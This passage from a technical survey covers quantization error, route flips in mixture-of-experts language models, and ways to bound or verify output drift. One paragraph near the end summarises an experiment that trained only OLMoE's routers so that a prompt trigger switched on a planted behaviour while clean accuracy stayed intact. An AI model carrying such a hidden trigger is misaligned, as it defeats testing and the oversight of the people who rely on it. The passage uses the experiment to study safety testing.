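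The next layer computes a score s = 0.6h, and quantization changes its weight to 0.5. The difference between the two scores is

s′ − s = 0.5h′ − 0.6h = 0.5(h′ − h) − 0.1h.

The term 0.5(h′ − h) lies between 0.025 and 0.05, and −0.1h lies between −0.14 and −0.07. Adding these intervals puts s′ − s between −0.115 and −0.02. The true range is narrower, from −0.09 to −0.045, because s′ − s equals −0.045x. The interval calculation bounds each term separately, so it includes combinations that cannot occur when both terms depend on the same x.

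Suppose a competing advisory has a constant score of 0.25 in both networks and the lowest score wins, as in ACAS Xu. Since s is at least 0.42, the competitor wins by at least 0.17 in the original network. Quantization lowers s by at most 0.115, so the competitor also wins in the quantized network for every x in the range. If the competitor's score were 0.35, the margin could be as small as 0.07, and the interval bound could not prove that it still wins. It would in fact always win, because s′ is never below 0.375, but proving this requires a more exact method.

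When its interval analysis fails, QEBVerif describes both networks in a single mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and passes it to a solver. QEBVerif also accounts for the rounding of activations, which the example leaves out. In a small network that Zhang and colleagues use as an illustration, quantizing only the weights gives a maximum error of 0.044, and quantizing the activations as well raises it to 0.067. In their experiments, the computed error intervals narrowed as the number of bits increased.

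For classifiers, QEBVerif bounds the error only in the score of the class that the original network predicts. This does not prove that the prediction stays the same, because quantization may also change another class's score. Certifying an ACAS Xu advisory would require bounds for all five scores, or for the differences between them. QEBVerif also compares the quantized network with a real-number function, so a reference model that runs in floating point needs an additional error term. Its final stage relies on Gurobi, the floating-point solver behind the MIPVerify results that Jia and Rinard disproved. A full certificate would therefore also require checking the solver's answers.

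### The size of the networks

Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Experiments have used networks that are tiny compared with language models.

| Work | Largest network tested | Arithmetic that the method models |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | 300 hidden neurons | Real numbers |
| Giacobbe and colleagues | 890 neurons | Integers, 6 to 10 bits |
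| Zhang and colleagues | 4,890 neurons | Integers, 4 to 10 bits, compared with real numbers |
| Szász and colleagues (existing verifiers) | About 4,800 hidden neurons, before adding the switches | Real numbers |

These size limits can be raised. Some newer verifiers are considerably faster because they divide a problem into parts and run much of the work on GPUs. Others handle larger networks by accepting looser bounds and returning "unknown" more often, which will also be necessary for routed language models. OLMoE-1B-7B, the small language model in which Gu studied route flips, still has roughly half a million times as many weights and constants as one ACAS Xu network, which has about 13,300.

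Bak and Tran's method depends much less on the size of the network, because it only has to run the network. It does require the number of possible inputs to be small, as it is in ACAS Xu once the system rounds its few measurements to a grid. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, far too many to run one by one.

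## Expert selection in quantized mixture-of-experts models

Exact verification does not scale to language models, so researchers have measured how quantization changes expert selection on samples of text. They run the reference and quantized models on the same text and compare the experts each selects for every token and layer. The number of changed selections alone does not measure the harm, because a substitute expert may produce nearly the same output as the one it replaces.

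Most of these studies measure harm by the loss, which is the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss is measured in nats, and a rise of 0.087 nats means that the geometric mean of p falls by about 8 per cent.

### Router margins and flip rates

Routers often choose between experts with nearly equal scores. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured the margin between the last selected expert and the first rejected one in OLMoE-1B-7B and in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model that selects 8 of 128 experts in each layer. The median margin was between 0.047 and 0.078 nats, depending on the model and the text. At 0.047 nats, the router's softmax gives the selected expert only about 5 per cent more weight. Between 62 and 79 per cent of selections had a margin below 0.1 nats.

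Margins this small make guarantees hard to prove. Under the margin rule, guaranteeing half of the selections would require proving an error bound e below about 0.024 to 0.039 on every router score. Rounding in the router alone can cause errors of about that size. Felicio kept the routers in bf16, in which scores between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. A token also passes through a router in each of OLMoE's 16 layers. If half of the selections in each layer had a guarantee, and the layers were independent, only 1 token in 65,536 would have a guarantee for its entire route.

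In *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted the expert selections that changed after quantization. They loaded three open models in fp16 and quantized each to 8 and 4 bits with bitsandbytes. They ran 100 exam-style prompts, which gave 119,952 token positions for OLMoE, and recorded the selected experts. Repeated runs at the same precision were bit-identical, so random variation between runs cannot explain the differences.

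Quantizing OLMoE's weights to 4 bits changed an average of 0.53 of the eight experts selected for each token in each layer, and quantizing them to 8 bits changed 0.22. Over 16 layers, the 4-bit model therefore replaces about 8 of the 128 experts that the reference model would use for a token. The vast majority of replacements involved the experts ranked eighth and ninth, where the margin is smallest.

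Selections lost an average of 0.53 experts, but some lost two, so fewer than 53 per cent of selections flipped. Sakthivel and colleagues also report the Jaccard drift, which helps to estimate the flip rate. It is 1 minus the fraction of experts appearing in either selection that appear in both. Replacing one expert of eight gives a drift of 1 − 7/9, or 0.222, and replacing two gives 1 − 6/10, or 0.4. The 4-bit model's average drift was 0.114. If no selection lost more than two experts, the two averages imply that about 39 per cent lost one and 7 per cent lost two, so roughly 46 per cent flipped. Felicio counted flips directly with other compression methods and found that 40 to 57 per cent of selections changed at 4 bits.

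| Model | Experts selected per layer | Experts replaced, 8 bits | Experts replaced, 4 bits | Rise in loss at 4 bits (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.025 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.058 |

The figures in the table come from Sakthivel and colleagues. Qwen3 had the most replacements at 4 bits, yet its loss rose less than OLMoE's. DeepSeek had the fewest, but the comparison is not quite fair because its routers stayed in fp16. Its code stores them in a form that bitsandbytes skips.

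Sakthivel and colleagues also found that a model loaded as "4-bit" can have full-precision experts. From version 5, the transformers library, which loads the models, packs a layer's experts into a single array that bitsandbytes does not recognise. Bitsandbytes then quantizes the attention layers but not the experts, and gives no error message. The team pinned the library to an earlier version and made their program stop if quantization left any expert weight unchanged. A certificate that gave only the model's name and "4-bit" would cover builds with and without quantized experts.

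### Replaying quantized routes at full precision

Across 16 quantization settings of OLMoE, Sakthivel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.907 between Jaccard drift and the rise in loss. The correlation does not show that route flips cause the rise, because coarser quantization also adds errors to the experts.

To separate the two effects, they recorded which experts the 4-bit model selected. They then ran the fp16 model on the same text and forced it to use those experts with its own full-precision weights. As a control, they forced the fp16 model to use its own recorded selections.

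| Weights | Routes | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| fp16 | fp16, chosen freely | 2.276696 |
| fp16 | fp16, replayed (control) | 2.276696 |
| fp16 | 4-bit, replayed | 2.279028 |
| 4-bit | 4-bit, chosen freely | 2.363338 |

The control reproduced the original loss to every printed digit, so the replay procedure itself adds no error. The 4-bit routes raised the loss by 0.0023 nats, or 2.7 per cent of the 4-bit model's total increase of 0.0866 nats. Sakthivel and colleagues conclude that experts near the selection boundary can substitute for each other, and they attribute the other 97.3 per cent of the increase to errors in the weights.

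That division assumes that the two effects add. In the replay, a token sent to a substitute expert is processed with unquantized weights, whereas in the deployed build the substitute is quantized too. If a wrong route does more damage in a model that already has other errors, the extra damage doesn't appear in the replay and is attributed to the weights instead.

Two other experiments with OLMoE also suggest that flips and loss are only loosely connected. Quantizing only the first four layers raised the loss almost as much as quantizing all sixteen (0.079 nats against 0.087), but caused less Jaccard drift (0.081 against 0.114). In the 8-bit format, Sakthivel and colleagues varied the threshold above which the library leaves activations unquantized. The drift stayed between 0.048 and 0.052, while the rise in loss ranged from 0.003 to 0.054.

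Sakthivel and colleagues also tested a common precaution, leaving the routers in fp16 and quantizing everything else. In the 4-bit model this lowered the drift by 20 per cent, from 0.114 to 0.091, so about four fifths of the drift came from changes in the routers' inputs. But quantization then raised the loss by 0.0979 nats instead of 0.0872. Keeping the routers in fp16 also reduced drift and slightly increased loss in the 8-bit model. The paper gives confidence intervals for drift but not for loss, and it does not explain why protecting the routers would do harm, so the increase might not recur with other prompts. Still, an engineer cannot assume that a build with fewer route flips has a lower loss.

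### Pinning reference routes under a quantized cache

Gu used a fuller design that disturbed only the KV cache of the same model, and obtained a much larger share for routing. In the simulated 4-bit cache, each stored vector had its own quantization step, equal to its largest absolute value divided by 7. The test text was 96 sequences from Wikipedia and the web, with 18,432 scored tokens. Every run received the true preceding text at each token, so an early error could not make two runs continue with different words.

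The design combines two caches with two sets of routes. In the exact run, the model has an exact cache and chooses its routes freely. In the 4-bit run, it has a 4-bit cache and again chooses freely. A third run has the 4-bit cache but uses the expert sets and expert weightings from the exact run, which Gu calls pinning. A fourth has the exact cache but uses the routes from the 4-bit run. The increases in loss over the exact run, in nats, were as follows.

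| | Routes from the exact run | Routes from the 4-bit run |
|---|---|---|
| Exact cache | 0 | 0.0092 |
| 4-bit cache | 0.0582 | 0.0757 |

The 4-bit cache raised the loss by 0.0757. When the routes were fixed to those of the exact run, the increase was only 0.0582, so the changed routes accounted for the other 0.0175, or 23.1% of the increase. Gu calls this share the route-mediated fraction.

The table shows Gu's preregistered re-run. The original run gave 0.31, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.20 to 0.41. Five repetitions in separate processes averaged 0.313, and a single test on text held back until the end gave 0.429, with an interval from 0.330 to 0.519. A second model, Qwen1.5-MoE, gave 0.290. The exact figure is unsettled, but routing caused a substantial part of the damage in all these simulated tests.

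The two effects were not additive. Changing the routes made the model worse by 0.0092 nats with the exact cache and by 0.0175 nats with the 4-bit cache, a difference of 0.0083 (interval 0.0039 to 0.0124). In this setting, a wrong route did about twice as much damage when the model's other values already contained errors.

The evidence from a real kernel is weaker. When Gu replaced the simulation with software that stores the cache in 4 bits, the share was 0.194, but the interval (−0.111 to 0.394) included zero. This kernel raised the loss by only 0.0082 nats, about a ninth of the simulated rise, which left little damage to divide between causes. The share fell to 0.129 at 3 bits and 0.090 at 2 bits, whereas in the simulation it rose to 0.58 as the disturbance became stronger, then fell slightly. An operator therefore cannot apply the figure of 0.31 to a serving system without measuring that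 system.

### Why the estimates differ

Felicio also made a compressed model follow the reference model's routes, by giving every router the reference model's scores, but counted token flips instead of measuring loss. Routing accounted for 7 to 15 per cent of token flips at 4 bits and 48 to 66 per cent at 8 bits.

| Study | What the test disturbed | Routes moved | Outcome | Routing's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
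| Sakthivel and colleagues | Weights, 4 bits | From the quantized model into the full-precision one | Loss | 2.7% |
| Gu | KV cache, simulated 4 bits | From the reference run into the quantized one | Loss | 31% (re-run 23%) |
| Felicio | Weights, 4 bits | From the reference model into the compressed one | Token flips | 7–15% |
| Felicio | Weights, 8 bits | From the reference model into the compressed one | Token flips | 48–66% |

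The direction in which the experimenter moves the routes explains part of the gap between the two measurements of loss. Gu's exact-cache row, like the replay by Sakthivel and colleagues, uses quantized routes in an otherwise accurate model. On that basis, routing's share in the re-run would be 0.0092/0.0757, or 12 per cent, instead of 23 per cent. The direction therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the elevenfold difference between the published shares.

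Routing's share of the damage also depends on what is quantized. Quantizing the weights puts errors into every expert, so much of the damage occurs even when the routes are right, whereas quantizing the cache leaves the experts exact. When Gu rounded expert weights to 3 and 4 bits instead of quantizing the cache, the estimated lower bound on routing's share was 0.115 to 0.123.

Those two differences do not explain the whole gap. Doubling the 2.7 per cent to allow for direction gives about 5 per cent, less than half of Gu's lower bound for quantized weights. The rest may come from the quantizers. Gu used plain rounding on the experts alone, while Sakthivel and colleagues used a more refined 4-bit format and also quantized the attention layers and routers. The texts also differed, which may have contributed. Running all four of Gu's combinations on the 4-bit build that Sakthivel and colleagues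 tested would help decide between these explanations.

The share of token flips is a different measure again, because a route flip can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first while barely changing the correct token's probability, and a large loss on one token counts as at most one token flip. The share is high at 8 bits, but there are far fewer token flips in total.

A rough calculation suggests why routing accounts for a larger share of the output change as precision improves. Let e be the typical size of the quantization error. Its direct effect on the output is proportional to e. The number of route flips is also roughly proportional to e, as with threshold tests, but each flip swaps a whole expert and changes the output by an amount that does not shrink with e. If these changes point in random directions, their combined size grows with the square root of their number, and therefore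 with √e. An 8-bit step is about 17 times smaller than a 4-bit step, so moving from 4 to 8 bits makes the effect of routing about 4.1 (√17) times larger relative to the direct effect.

If we also assume that the two effects are independent, so that their squares add, and that token flips are proportional to the total, a share of 7 to 15 per cent at 4 bits becomes 48 to 64 per cent at 8 bits, close to what Felicio measured. The match may be partly luck, because route flips cannot stay proportional to e when about half of the selections already flip at 4 bits. Felicio also notes that exact ties between bf16 router scores may account for some of the share at 8 bits.

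### Finding flips and finding harmful flips

If most flips are harmless, an operator would like to correct only the harmful ones. The margin is a natural signal to use because the deployed build can compute it without running the reference model. Gu measured how well the margin predicts flips using AUC, the same metric as the AUROC mentioned earlier. Here, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen token whose selection flipped has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen token whose selection did not. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

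The margin had an AUC of 0.772 for detecting flips and 0.490 for separating harmful flips from the others. Gu called a flip harmful if pinning the reference routes lowered the loss on that token, which was true of 57 per cent of flips. Many of the rest helped, since the substitute expert sometimes gives the correct token a higher probability. In another model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, harmful flips added 0.204 nats to the loss and beneficial ones removed 0.182, offsetting about nine tenths of the harm.

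A small margin means that two experts' scores are close, but it does not show which expert will do better on the token. The harm also builds up over several layers. Gu used the margin in the last layer, but even among tokens with no flip in that layer, pinning lowered the loss for 55 per cent, because routes had changed in earlier layers.

More information from the routers did not help. Gu trained predictors on 80 features, including the margins and the entropy (a measure of how evenly a router spreads its weight) in all 16 layers. On 2,553 flipped tokens, they had AUCs of 0.508 and 0.512, with intervals that included 0.5. This result covers only router statistics, and a predictor that uses the model's full internal activations might do better.

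Gu then ran selective repair on OLMoE, pinning the reference route only for chosen tokens. Choosing tokens by margin recovered 3.6 per cent of the damage from routing, while choosing the same number at random recovered 8.4 per cent. Choosing them with the true harm labels recovered only 8.9 per cent. One reason may be that the labels come from a run with every route pinned, so they do not measure the effect of repairing one token while its neighbours keep their changed routes.

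### Training the quantized model to keep its routes

Engineers can also try to prevent flips when they quantize the model. Many methods use a calibration step, in which the engineer runs a small set of texts through the original and quantized models and adjusts settings such as the step sizes to bring the two closer. The usual target is the output of each block of layers. *Value-and-Structure Alignment for Routing-Consistent Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) points out that a block's output can be close to the original even though its router selects different experts. The method in that paper therefore minimises

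L = L_recon + λ L_router,

where L_recon is the error in the block's output, L_router is a penalty for differences in routing, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

*EAQuant* (2025) uses a penalty that combines the squared error in the router's scores with the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, applied to the routing probabilities. Neither term directly measures whether the selected set changes. In the earlier example, experts A, B and C have scores of 2.10, 1.95 and 1.90, and the router selects two of them. If quantization changes the scores to 2.10, 1.92 and 1.93, both terms are small, but C replaces B. Both terms are far larger if the scores become 2.50, 1.95 and 1.90, even though the router still selects A and B.

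Park, Lee and Kim, in *DREAM-MoE*, address this by preserving the gaps between the selected experts and the rejected experts just below the boundary. They also penalise changes in the next layer's router, because most of the disturbance to a router comes from earlier layers. In tests on three models at 3 and 4 bits, the method had the best average accuracy in five of six settings. Like any calibration method, it reduces changes in expert selection on the calibration texts but gives no guarantee for other inputs.

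All of these penalties treat every route flip as a fault. The same team dropped that assumption in *SRA-MoE* after finding many tokens whose routes changed greatly while the model's output barely changed. The method first compares the output distributions of the original and quantized models on the calibration text. It then trains the routers to match the original routes mainly on the tokens whose output changed noticeably. It focuses on these tokens because its capacity to correct routes is limited, and an adjustment that restores one token's route can disturb another's.

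Park, Lee and Kim report in *Two papers discussing quantization methods specialized for MoE LLMs*, a summary on their company's website, that the method selected about 49 per cent of tokens at 4 bits and 57 per cent at 3 bits. One 3-bit model scored 72.1, 55.4 and 67.2 on three benchmarks with this method, compared with 69.6, 52.5 and 64.7 when routes were matched on all tokens. The summary does not name the benchmarks or give intervals, so these gains need independent confirmation.

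The method does not conflict with Gu's failure to find harmful flips, because during calibration the engineer has the original model's outputs, which the operator of a deployed build lacks. But a changed output does not show that a route flip caused the change. If Sakthivel and colleagues' replay result for quantized weights is correct, the error in many of the selected tokens comes mainly from the experts, and restoring the routes will not remove it.

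Another reason not to match every route is that quantization damages some experts more than others, so the original choice may no longer be the best one for the quantized model. *GEMQ* (2026) describes a method that lets routes change by freezing the quantized experts and retraining only the routers to predict the calibration text. For Mixtral-8×7B, this took less than a minute on three GPUs, with 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens. *ProQuant* (2026) notes that retraining on a small set of texts may bias the routers towards the experts that those texts use most.

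A router retrained to predict text can lower the loss by moving away from the reference model, so a lower loss is no evidence that the earlier safety results still hold. A method that instead matches the reference model's outputs tries to preserve the behaviour that testers examined.

### What an average over ordinary text can miss

The finding that experts can replace each other comes from average loss on exam-style prompts, but a safety claim may concern behaviour that such prompts never elicit. In *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, Chowdhury, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified two-layer model that experts which learn rarer features respond more weakly, and that accuracy is more sensitive to quantizing them. They therefore give those experts more bits. A test with few rare inputs would give little weight to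 damage in these experts.

A behaviour can also depend on a single expert in each layer. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* reports an experiment on OLMoE-1B-7B in which researchers trained only the routers so that a trigger in the prompt produced a target behaviour. The model kept its accuracy on clean inputs and showed the behaviour on about 99.8 per cent of triggered ones. Blocking the one expert in each layer that the routers favoured for triggered inputs cut this to about 23 per cent, while blocking comparable experts had little effect. The experiment shows that a change of route can switch a behaviour on or off without affecting ordinary accuracy, although the researchers had planted the behaviour, and blocking an expert everywhere is much more drastic than replacing the eighth choice with the ninth. To find out whether route flips affect a particular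 behaviour, testers can run the replay and pinning experiments on prompts that elicit it and count how often the behaviour changes, rather than average the loss.

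## Proving a bound on output drift when the route can change

Replay and pinning experiments measure drift only on the prompts testers choose, whereas a proved bound has to hold for every declared input, including those on which a router selects different experts after the change. It is easier to first bound the drift when every route stays the same, then add the drift a route flip can cause.

### Drift along a fixed route

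A function f has Lipschitz constant L on a set of inputs if ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for any two inputs in the set, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The error in the output is therefore at most L times the error in the input.

Let dₗ be the drift that enters layer l, and let ηₗ be the largest new error that the layer's own rounding and quantization can add when both builds receive the same input. The old drift grows by a factor of at most Lₗ and the new error adds to it, so

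dₗ₊₁ ≤ Lₗdₗ + ηₗ.

Each layer's error is multiplied by the constants of all later layers. If every layer has the same L and η, the bound after n layers is η(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1). For 16 layers and η = 0.01, this gives 0.36 when L = 1.1, 13 when L = 1.5 and 655 when L = 2.

Soltanalian derives the constants for each part of a transformer. Attention mixes information between tokens, so he measures drift as the largest change across all tokens in the text. If errors change each attention score by at most ηₛ and each value vector by at most ηᵥ, and no value vector is longer than B, the result of attention changes by at most ηᵥ + Bηₛ before the next matrix multiplication. For an MoE layer with a fixed set of experts, the constant is at most L_E + B_E L_π, where L_E is the experts' Lipschitz constant, B_E is the greatest length of an expert's output, and L_π limits how fast the router's weights change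 with its input.

Normalization can make these bounds useless. A LayerNorm step rescales each vector to a standard spread, which multiplies an error by at most γ/√ε, where γ is the largest learned scale factor and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. With γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, a common setting, this limit is about 316. Errors grow that much only when a vector's entries are almost equal. If the certificate covers only vectors whose entries have a standard deviation of at least 1, the factor for small errors is about 1, but the engineer then has to prove that the vectors in both builds meet that condition.

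### The jump at a swap

Suppose the score of a selected expert A falls until it equals the score of a rejected expert B. Equal scores give equal weights g, so the layer adds gE_A(x) just before the swap and gE_B(x) just after it. The other experts' contributions do not change. The output therefore jumps by

g‖E_A(x) − E_B(x)‖.

If g = 0.06 and the distance between the two experts' outputs is 1.2, the jump is 0.072. A smaller rounding error makes the swap less likely but does not shrink the jump. The jump is zero only if g is zero or the two experts produce the same output for x. In a router that selects a single expert and rescales its weight to 1, the jump is 1.2.

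The formula also works near a tie. Under the margin rule, the route can flip only if the margin is at most 2e, where e bounds the error in each score. If the router does not rescale the weights after selection, as in OLMoE, B's weight is then at least exp(−2e) times A's. For e = 0.05, the two weights differ by less than 10 per cent, which adds at most 0.006 times the length of E_B(x) to the jump.

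Measuring the distance between two experts' outputs for every possible x is impractical, so a proof may have to use the limit B_E on the length of each output. Two outputs are then at most 2B_E apart, so the jump is at most 2gB_E. With g = 0.06 and B_E = 1, the bound on the jump is 0.12. For a router that gives k selected experts equal weights, Soltanalian's limit is 2B_E/k, which is 0.25 for eight experts and the same B_E.

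Adding the jump gives a bound that remains valid when routes change:

dₗ₊₁ ≤ Lₗdₗ + ηₗ + Jₗ.

Jₗ is zero if the margin in layer l exceeds twice the score error. Otherwise it is the largest change that the possible swaps could cause, and these swaps may involve several experts if several scores are close together. With L = 1.1, one jump of 0.072 in the first of 16 layers grows to as much as 0.30 by the last, nearly as large as the 0.36 from all the ordinary errors combined. If every layer could have such a jump, the total bound would be 2.9.

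### Feedback between route and state

In a stack of layers, the drift also determines which jumps the engineer can rule out. A flip changes the token's vector, from which later routers compute their scores. If a router's scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1, a jump of 0.072 can change each score in the next layer by up to 0.072, so only selections with margins above 0.144 are certain to stay the same. The next possible flip increases the drift again, and after a few layers the bound may have to include a jump everywhere.

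Soltanalian gives conditions that limit this feedback. He treats depth as a continuous time t from 0 to T, which D layers approximate in steps of length h = T/D. The scores vary continuously with t, and two experts swap ranks when their scores cross.

The theorem requires isolated ties. Only one pair of experts may swap at a time, and the scores in every other relevant pair must be far enough apart that errors cannot bring in a third expert. The gap between the two swapping scores must also pass through zero at a rate of at least ν, so it cannot touch zero without crossing it or stay there.

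Under these conditions, the deployed build makes the same swap slightly early or late. Let E be a bound on the drift in the state, L the sensitivity of the score gap to that drift, and a the error in the gap from other causes. The two builds can select different experts only within

w = (a + LE)/ν

of the reference swap. Soltanalian calls this interval the event window. Outside all such windows, the two builds use the same experts.

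Inside a window, the wrong expert can push the state off course at a rate of at most Δ. The window has length 2w, so it adds up to 2wΔ to the drift, and later layers may amplify this by a factor S. Because w itself contains E, the drift appears on both sides of the bound:

E ≤ b + χE, where χ = 2SΔL/ν.

The term b collects the errors that do not depend on E. If χ is below 1, which is the small-gain condition, then E ≤ b/(1 − χ). Drift widens the window and a wider window causes more drift, but under this condition each round adds less drift than the one before. With several swaps, χ is the sum of their separate contributions.

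For example, let S = 2, Δ = 0.1, L = 1, a = 0.05 and ν = 1, with 16 steps over a total depth of 1, so h = 1/16. Then χ = 0.4. Suppose the drift along the reference route is at most 0.02. The gap error adds 2SΔa/ν = 0.02, and an allowance for the finite steps adds 2ShΔ = 0.025, so b = 0.065. The drift is therefore at most 0.065/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.108, and the window extends 0.158, or about two and a half layers, on each side of the swap. If the scores cross half as fast (ν = 0.5), χ rises to 0.8, the drift bound to 0.425 and the half-width to 0.95. That window covers the whole network, so the tie is no longer isolated and the theorem does not apply. At ν = 0.4, χ reaches 1 and the theorem gives no bound.

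The theorem does not rule out the deployed router switching back and forth inside a window, because a tiny error can push the gap across zero many times. To prove that the router switches exactly once, Soltanalian needs a further limit on how fast the error in the gap changes. He suggests hysteresis as an alternative, where the router switches only after the new expert has a clear lead.

Unlike a margin proof, this analysis covers route changes. Continuous scores cannot change order without passing through a tie, so a margin that stays above zero along the whole path proves that the route never changes. It does not show what a flip would do. Soltanalian calls such a result a "frozen-route stability theorem". His routing experiment varies only a fixed margin, and he says it does not test the theorem about changing routes. He illustrates the event window with a constructed example, not a trained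 MoE model.

The theorem is also hard to apply to a model such as OLMoE. Each layer has its own router and experts, so expert A in one layer has no counterpart in the next, and the gap need not vary smoothly with depth. Near-ties are also too common to treat as isolated events. The theorem suits a network that applies the same experts repeatedly in many small steps.

### A loss estimate that assumes fixed routes

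An engineer may care more about the expected rise in loss than about the worst possible drift. *Quality-Constrained Routing over a Fixed Pool of Quantized Mixture-of-Experts Instances* estimates it with a Taylor expansion. If δ is the change that quantization makes to the experts' weights, the loss changes by

∇L·δ + ½δᵀHδ + R, with |R| ≤ M‖δ‖³/6.

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, H contains its second derivatives, and M bounds its third derivatives. If the errors average to zero and are uncorrelated between experts, the first term also averages to zero. The second term then falls by a factor of four with each extra bit, because each bit halves the typical error.

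The expansion requires that no selected expert changes order with a rejected one anywhere between the original weights and the quantized ones. If such a flip occurs, the loss can jump, and the formula needs a correction separate from the remainder R, so the bound on R does not cover it. The paper names this correction but does not bound it, whereas Soltanalian bounds the effect of flips under strict conditions.

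A good fit to the formula is weak evidence that routes stayed fixed, as measurements from the same paper show. The researchers quantized all 6,144 experts of a Qwen model and ran 88 prompts. The loss rose by an average of 0.051 nats at 4 bits, 0.183 at 3 bits and 0.944 at 2 bits. The increase grew 3.6-fold from 4 to 3 bits and 5.2-fold from 3 to 2, not far from the predicted factor of four. Yet the formula's condition of fixed routes had failed at 2 bits, where the routers retained only 82.6 per cent of the full top-8 selection and 95.7 per cent of the first choices.

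### How many selections a margin test can certify

In the models that Felicio measured, 62 to 79 per cent of router margins were below 0.1 nats. If an engineer proves that quantization changes each score by at most 0.05 nats, the margin rule certifies only selections with margins above 0.1 nats, which are the remaining 21 to 38 per cent.

A token's route is certified only if the routing decision is guaranteed in every layer. If at most 38% of tokens have that guarantee in each of 16 layers, and margins are independent across layers, the certified share is at most 0.38¹⁶, or about 1 in 5 million. At 21% per layer, it is about 1 in 70 billion.

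The share of tokens with a certified route depends heavily on the assumption that layers are independent. If the same tokens had wide margins in every layer, the share would be 21 to 38 per cent. Without any assumption about how the layers are related, it could be between zero and 38 per cent. Testers can avoid the assumption by recording each token's smallest margin across all layers and counting the tokens for which it exceeds 0.1.

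Even that count would be too optimistic, because it assumes the same score error in every layer, while the bound on drift normally grows with depth. A changed route for one token can also change the scores of later tokens through attention. To certify every route in a 100-token text, the engineer would need all 1,600 selections to pass.

A rough model treats the layers as independent and the margins as exponentially distributed, with Felicio's medians of 0.047 to 0.078 nats. These distributions put 59 to 77 per cent of margins below 0.1 nats, close to the measured range. Under this model, certifying the full route of 90 per cent of tokens requires an error of at most 0.0002 to 0.0004 nats per score. Rounding a score between 8 and 16 to bf16 can alone cause an error of 0.031, roughly 80 to 140 times too large. The router would have to compute its scores in a more precise format, and the layers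 before it would have to be almost exact.

Low coverage also rules out sending every uncertified token to the reference model, because nearly all tokens would go there. That fallback would be similar to the flight software returning a warning near a threshold. Sending only the tokens with harmful route flips would require another signal, because the margin predicts whether a flip will happen but not whether it will do damage.

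### Checking attention while the model runs

A bound for one actual input can be much tighter than a bound for every possible input. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (Calver, 2026) describes a system that quantizes the KV cache and calculates a bound for the current input each time it runs an attention head, one of the parallel attention computations within a layer. If a check fails, the system can return to full precision.

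The graphics processor's memory holds 8-bit keys and 4-bit values in blocks of 16 tokens, and system memory holds the 16-bit originals. At each step, each attention head uses the 8-bit keys to estimate how much attention every block will receive. It then fetches the original keys for the blocks with the highest estimates until those blocks cover 99.5 per cent of the estimated attention, up to 128 blocks.

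The bound has one term for keys and one for values. Errors in the keys change the attention weights. Half the sum of these changes is the total variation between the two sets of weights, and the output moves by at most twice the total variation times V, the length of the longest value vector. Errors in the values enter through a weighted average, so the average error cannot exceed the largest one. The distance between the quantized output and the same computation with an unquantized cache is at most

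2V exp(2u) α (exp(2u) − 1) + Σ ρ_b r_b.

Here u is an upper bound on the score error from the 8-bit keys, and α is the estimated share of attention on blocks that still use those keys. The factor exp(2u) allows for errors in that estimate. For each block b, ρ_b is its share of attention and r_b is the largest error in its value vectors. The system measures r_b when it quantizes the block, while it still has the original vectors.

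With u = 0.18, which Calver gives as typical, and α = 0.005, the key term is about 0.006V. It can be far larger when a head spreads its attention widely, because the limit of 128 blocks covers only 2,048 tokens, or 1.6 per cent of a 128K-token text. If half the attention fell outside those blocks, the key term would be about 0.62V. The bound would still be correct, but too loose to constrain the output much.

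Calver's formula is also looser than necessary. For a head that uses 8-bit keys throughout, it bounds the total variation by tanh(u), or 0.178 in this example. Soltanalian's softmax inequality gives a bound of u/2, or 0.09.

After computing the bound, the system has several levels of fallback. It can fetch more keys, or fetch the original values for any block that contributes more than 0.05 to the value term. It can also recompute one head, or a whole layer, from the originals with the standard attention program. Each head therefore returns either an output with a known error bound or the full-precision result for its current inputs. The known bound can be large. An operator can set a limit on the total, but the policy in Calver's experiments does not include one.

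One of the checks applies the margin rule to attention. Full-precision scores may rank a different block first than the 8-bit scores did, which matters when the model has to find one fact in a long text. The system recomputes the head if the two sets of scores rank different fetched blocks first, or if the 8-bit score of any unfetched block, plus u, exceeds the best full-precision score. The allowance is u instead of 2u because only one of the two scores contains quantization error. On book text of 64K tokens, the second test failed 10,221 times in 500 steps. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the failure rate was about 2 per cent if every failure concerned one head at one step.

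The system saves graphics memory by using more memory overall. The quantized cache and its annotations take 56 per cent as much space as a 16-bit cache, but keeping the originals takes about 16 GB of system memory for a 128K-token text. Together they take 156 per cent as much space as the 16-bit cache alone, plus a scratch area for recently fetched blocks. Recomputing a whole layer also briefly takes about 0.5 GB of graphics memory. In the prototype, the ranking check took 28.3 per cent of the time of each step at 64K tokens, mostly because Python code coordinates it. The recomputation it triggered added less than 2 per cent.

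In Calver's trials that asked Llama 3.1-8B to retrieve one fact from a long text, the model succeeded 39 to 66 per cent of the time with the full-precision cache. With quantized formats and no checks or fallback, it succeeded 5 to 10 per cent of the time. When the checks and fallback were used with the same formats, the results did not differ significantly from those of the full-precision cache.

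These local bounds do not guarantee the behaviour of the whole model, and Calver does not claim that they do. On RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks, the checked system scored 6.9 percentage points below the full-precision cache at 8K tokens, even though every head had returned either a bounded or a recomputed output. Using the original values instead of the 4-bit ones reduced the gap to 0.4 points.

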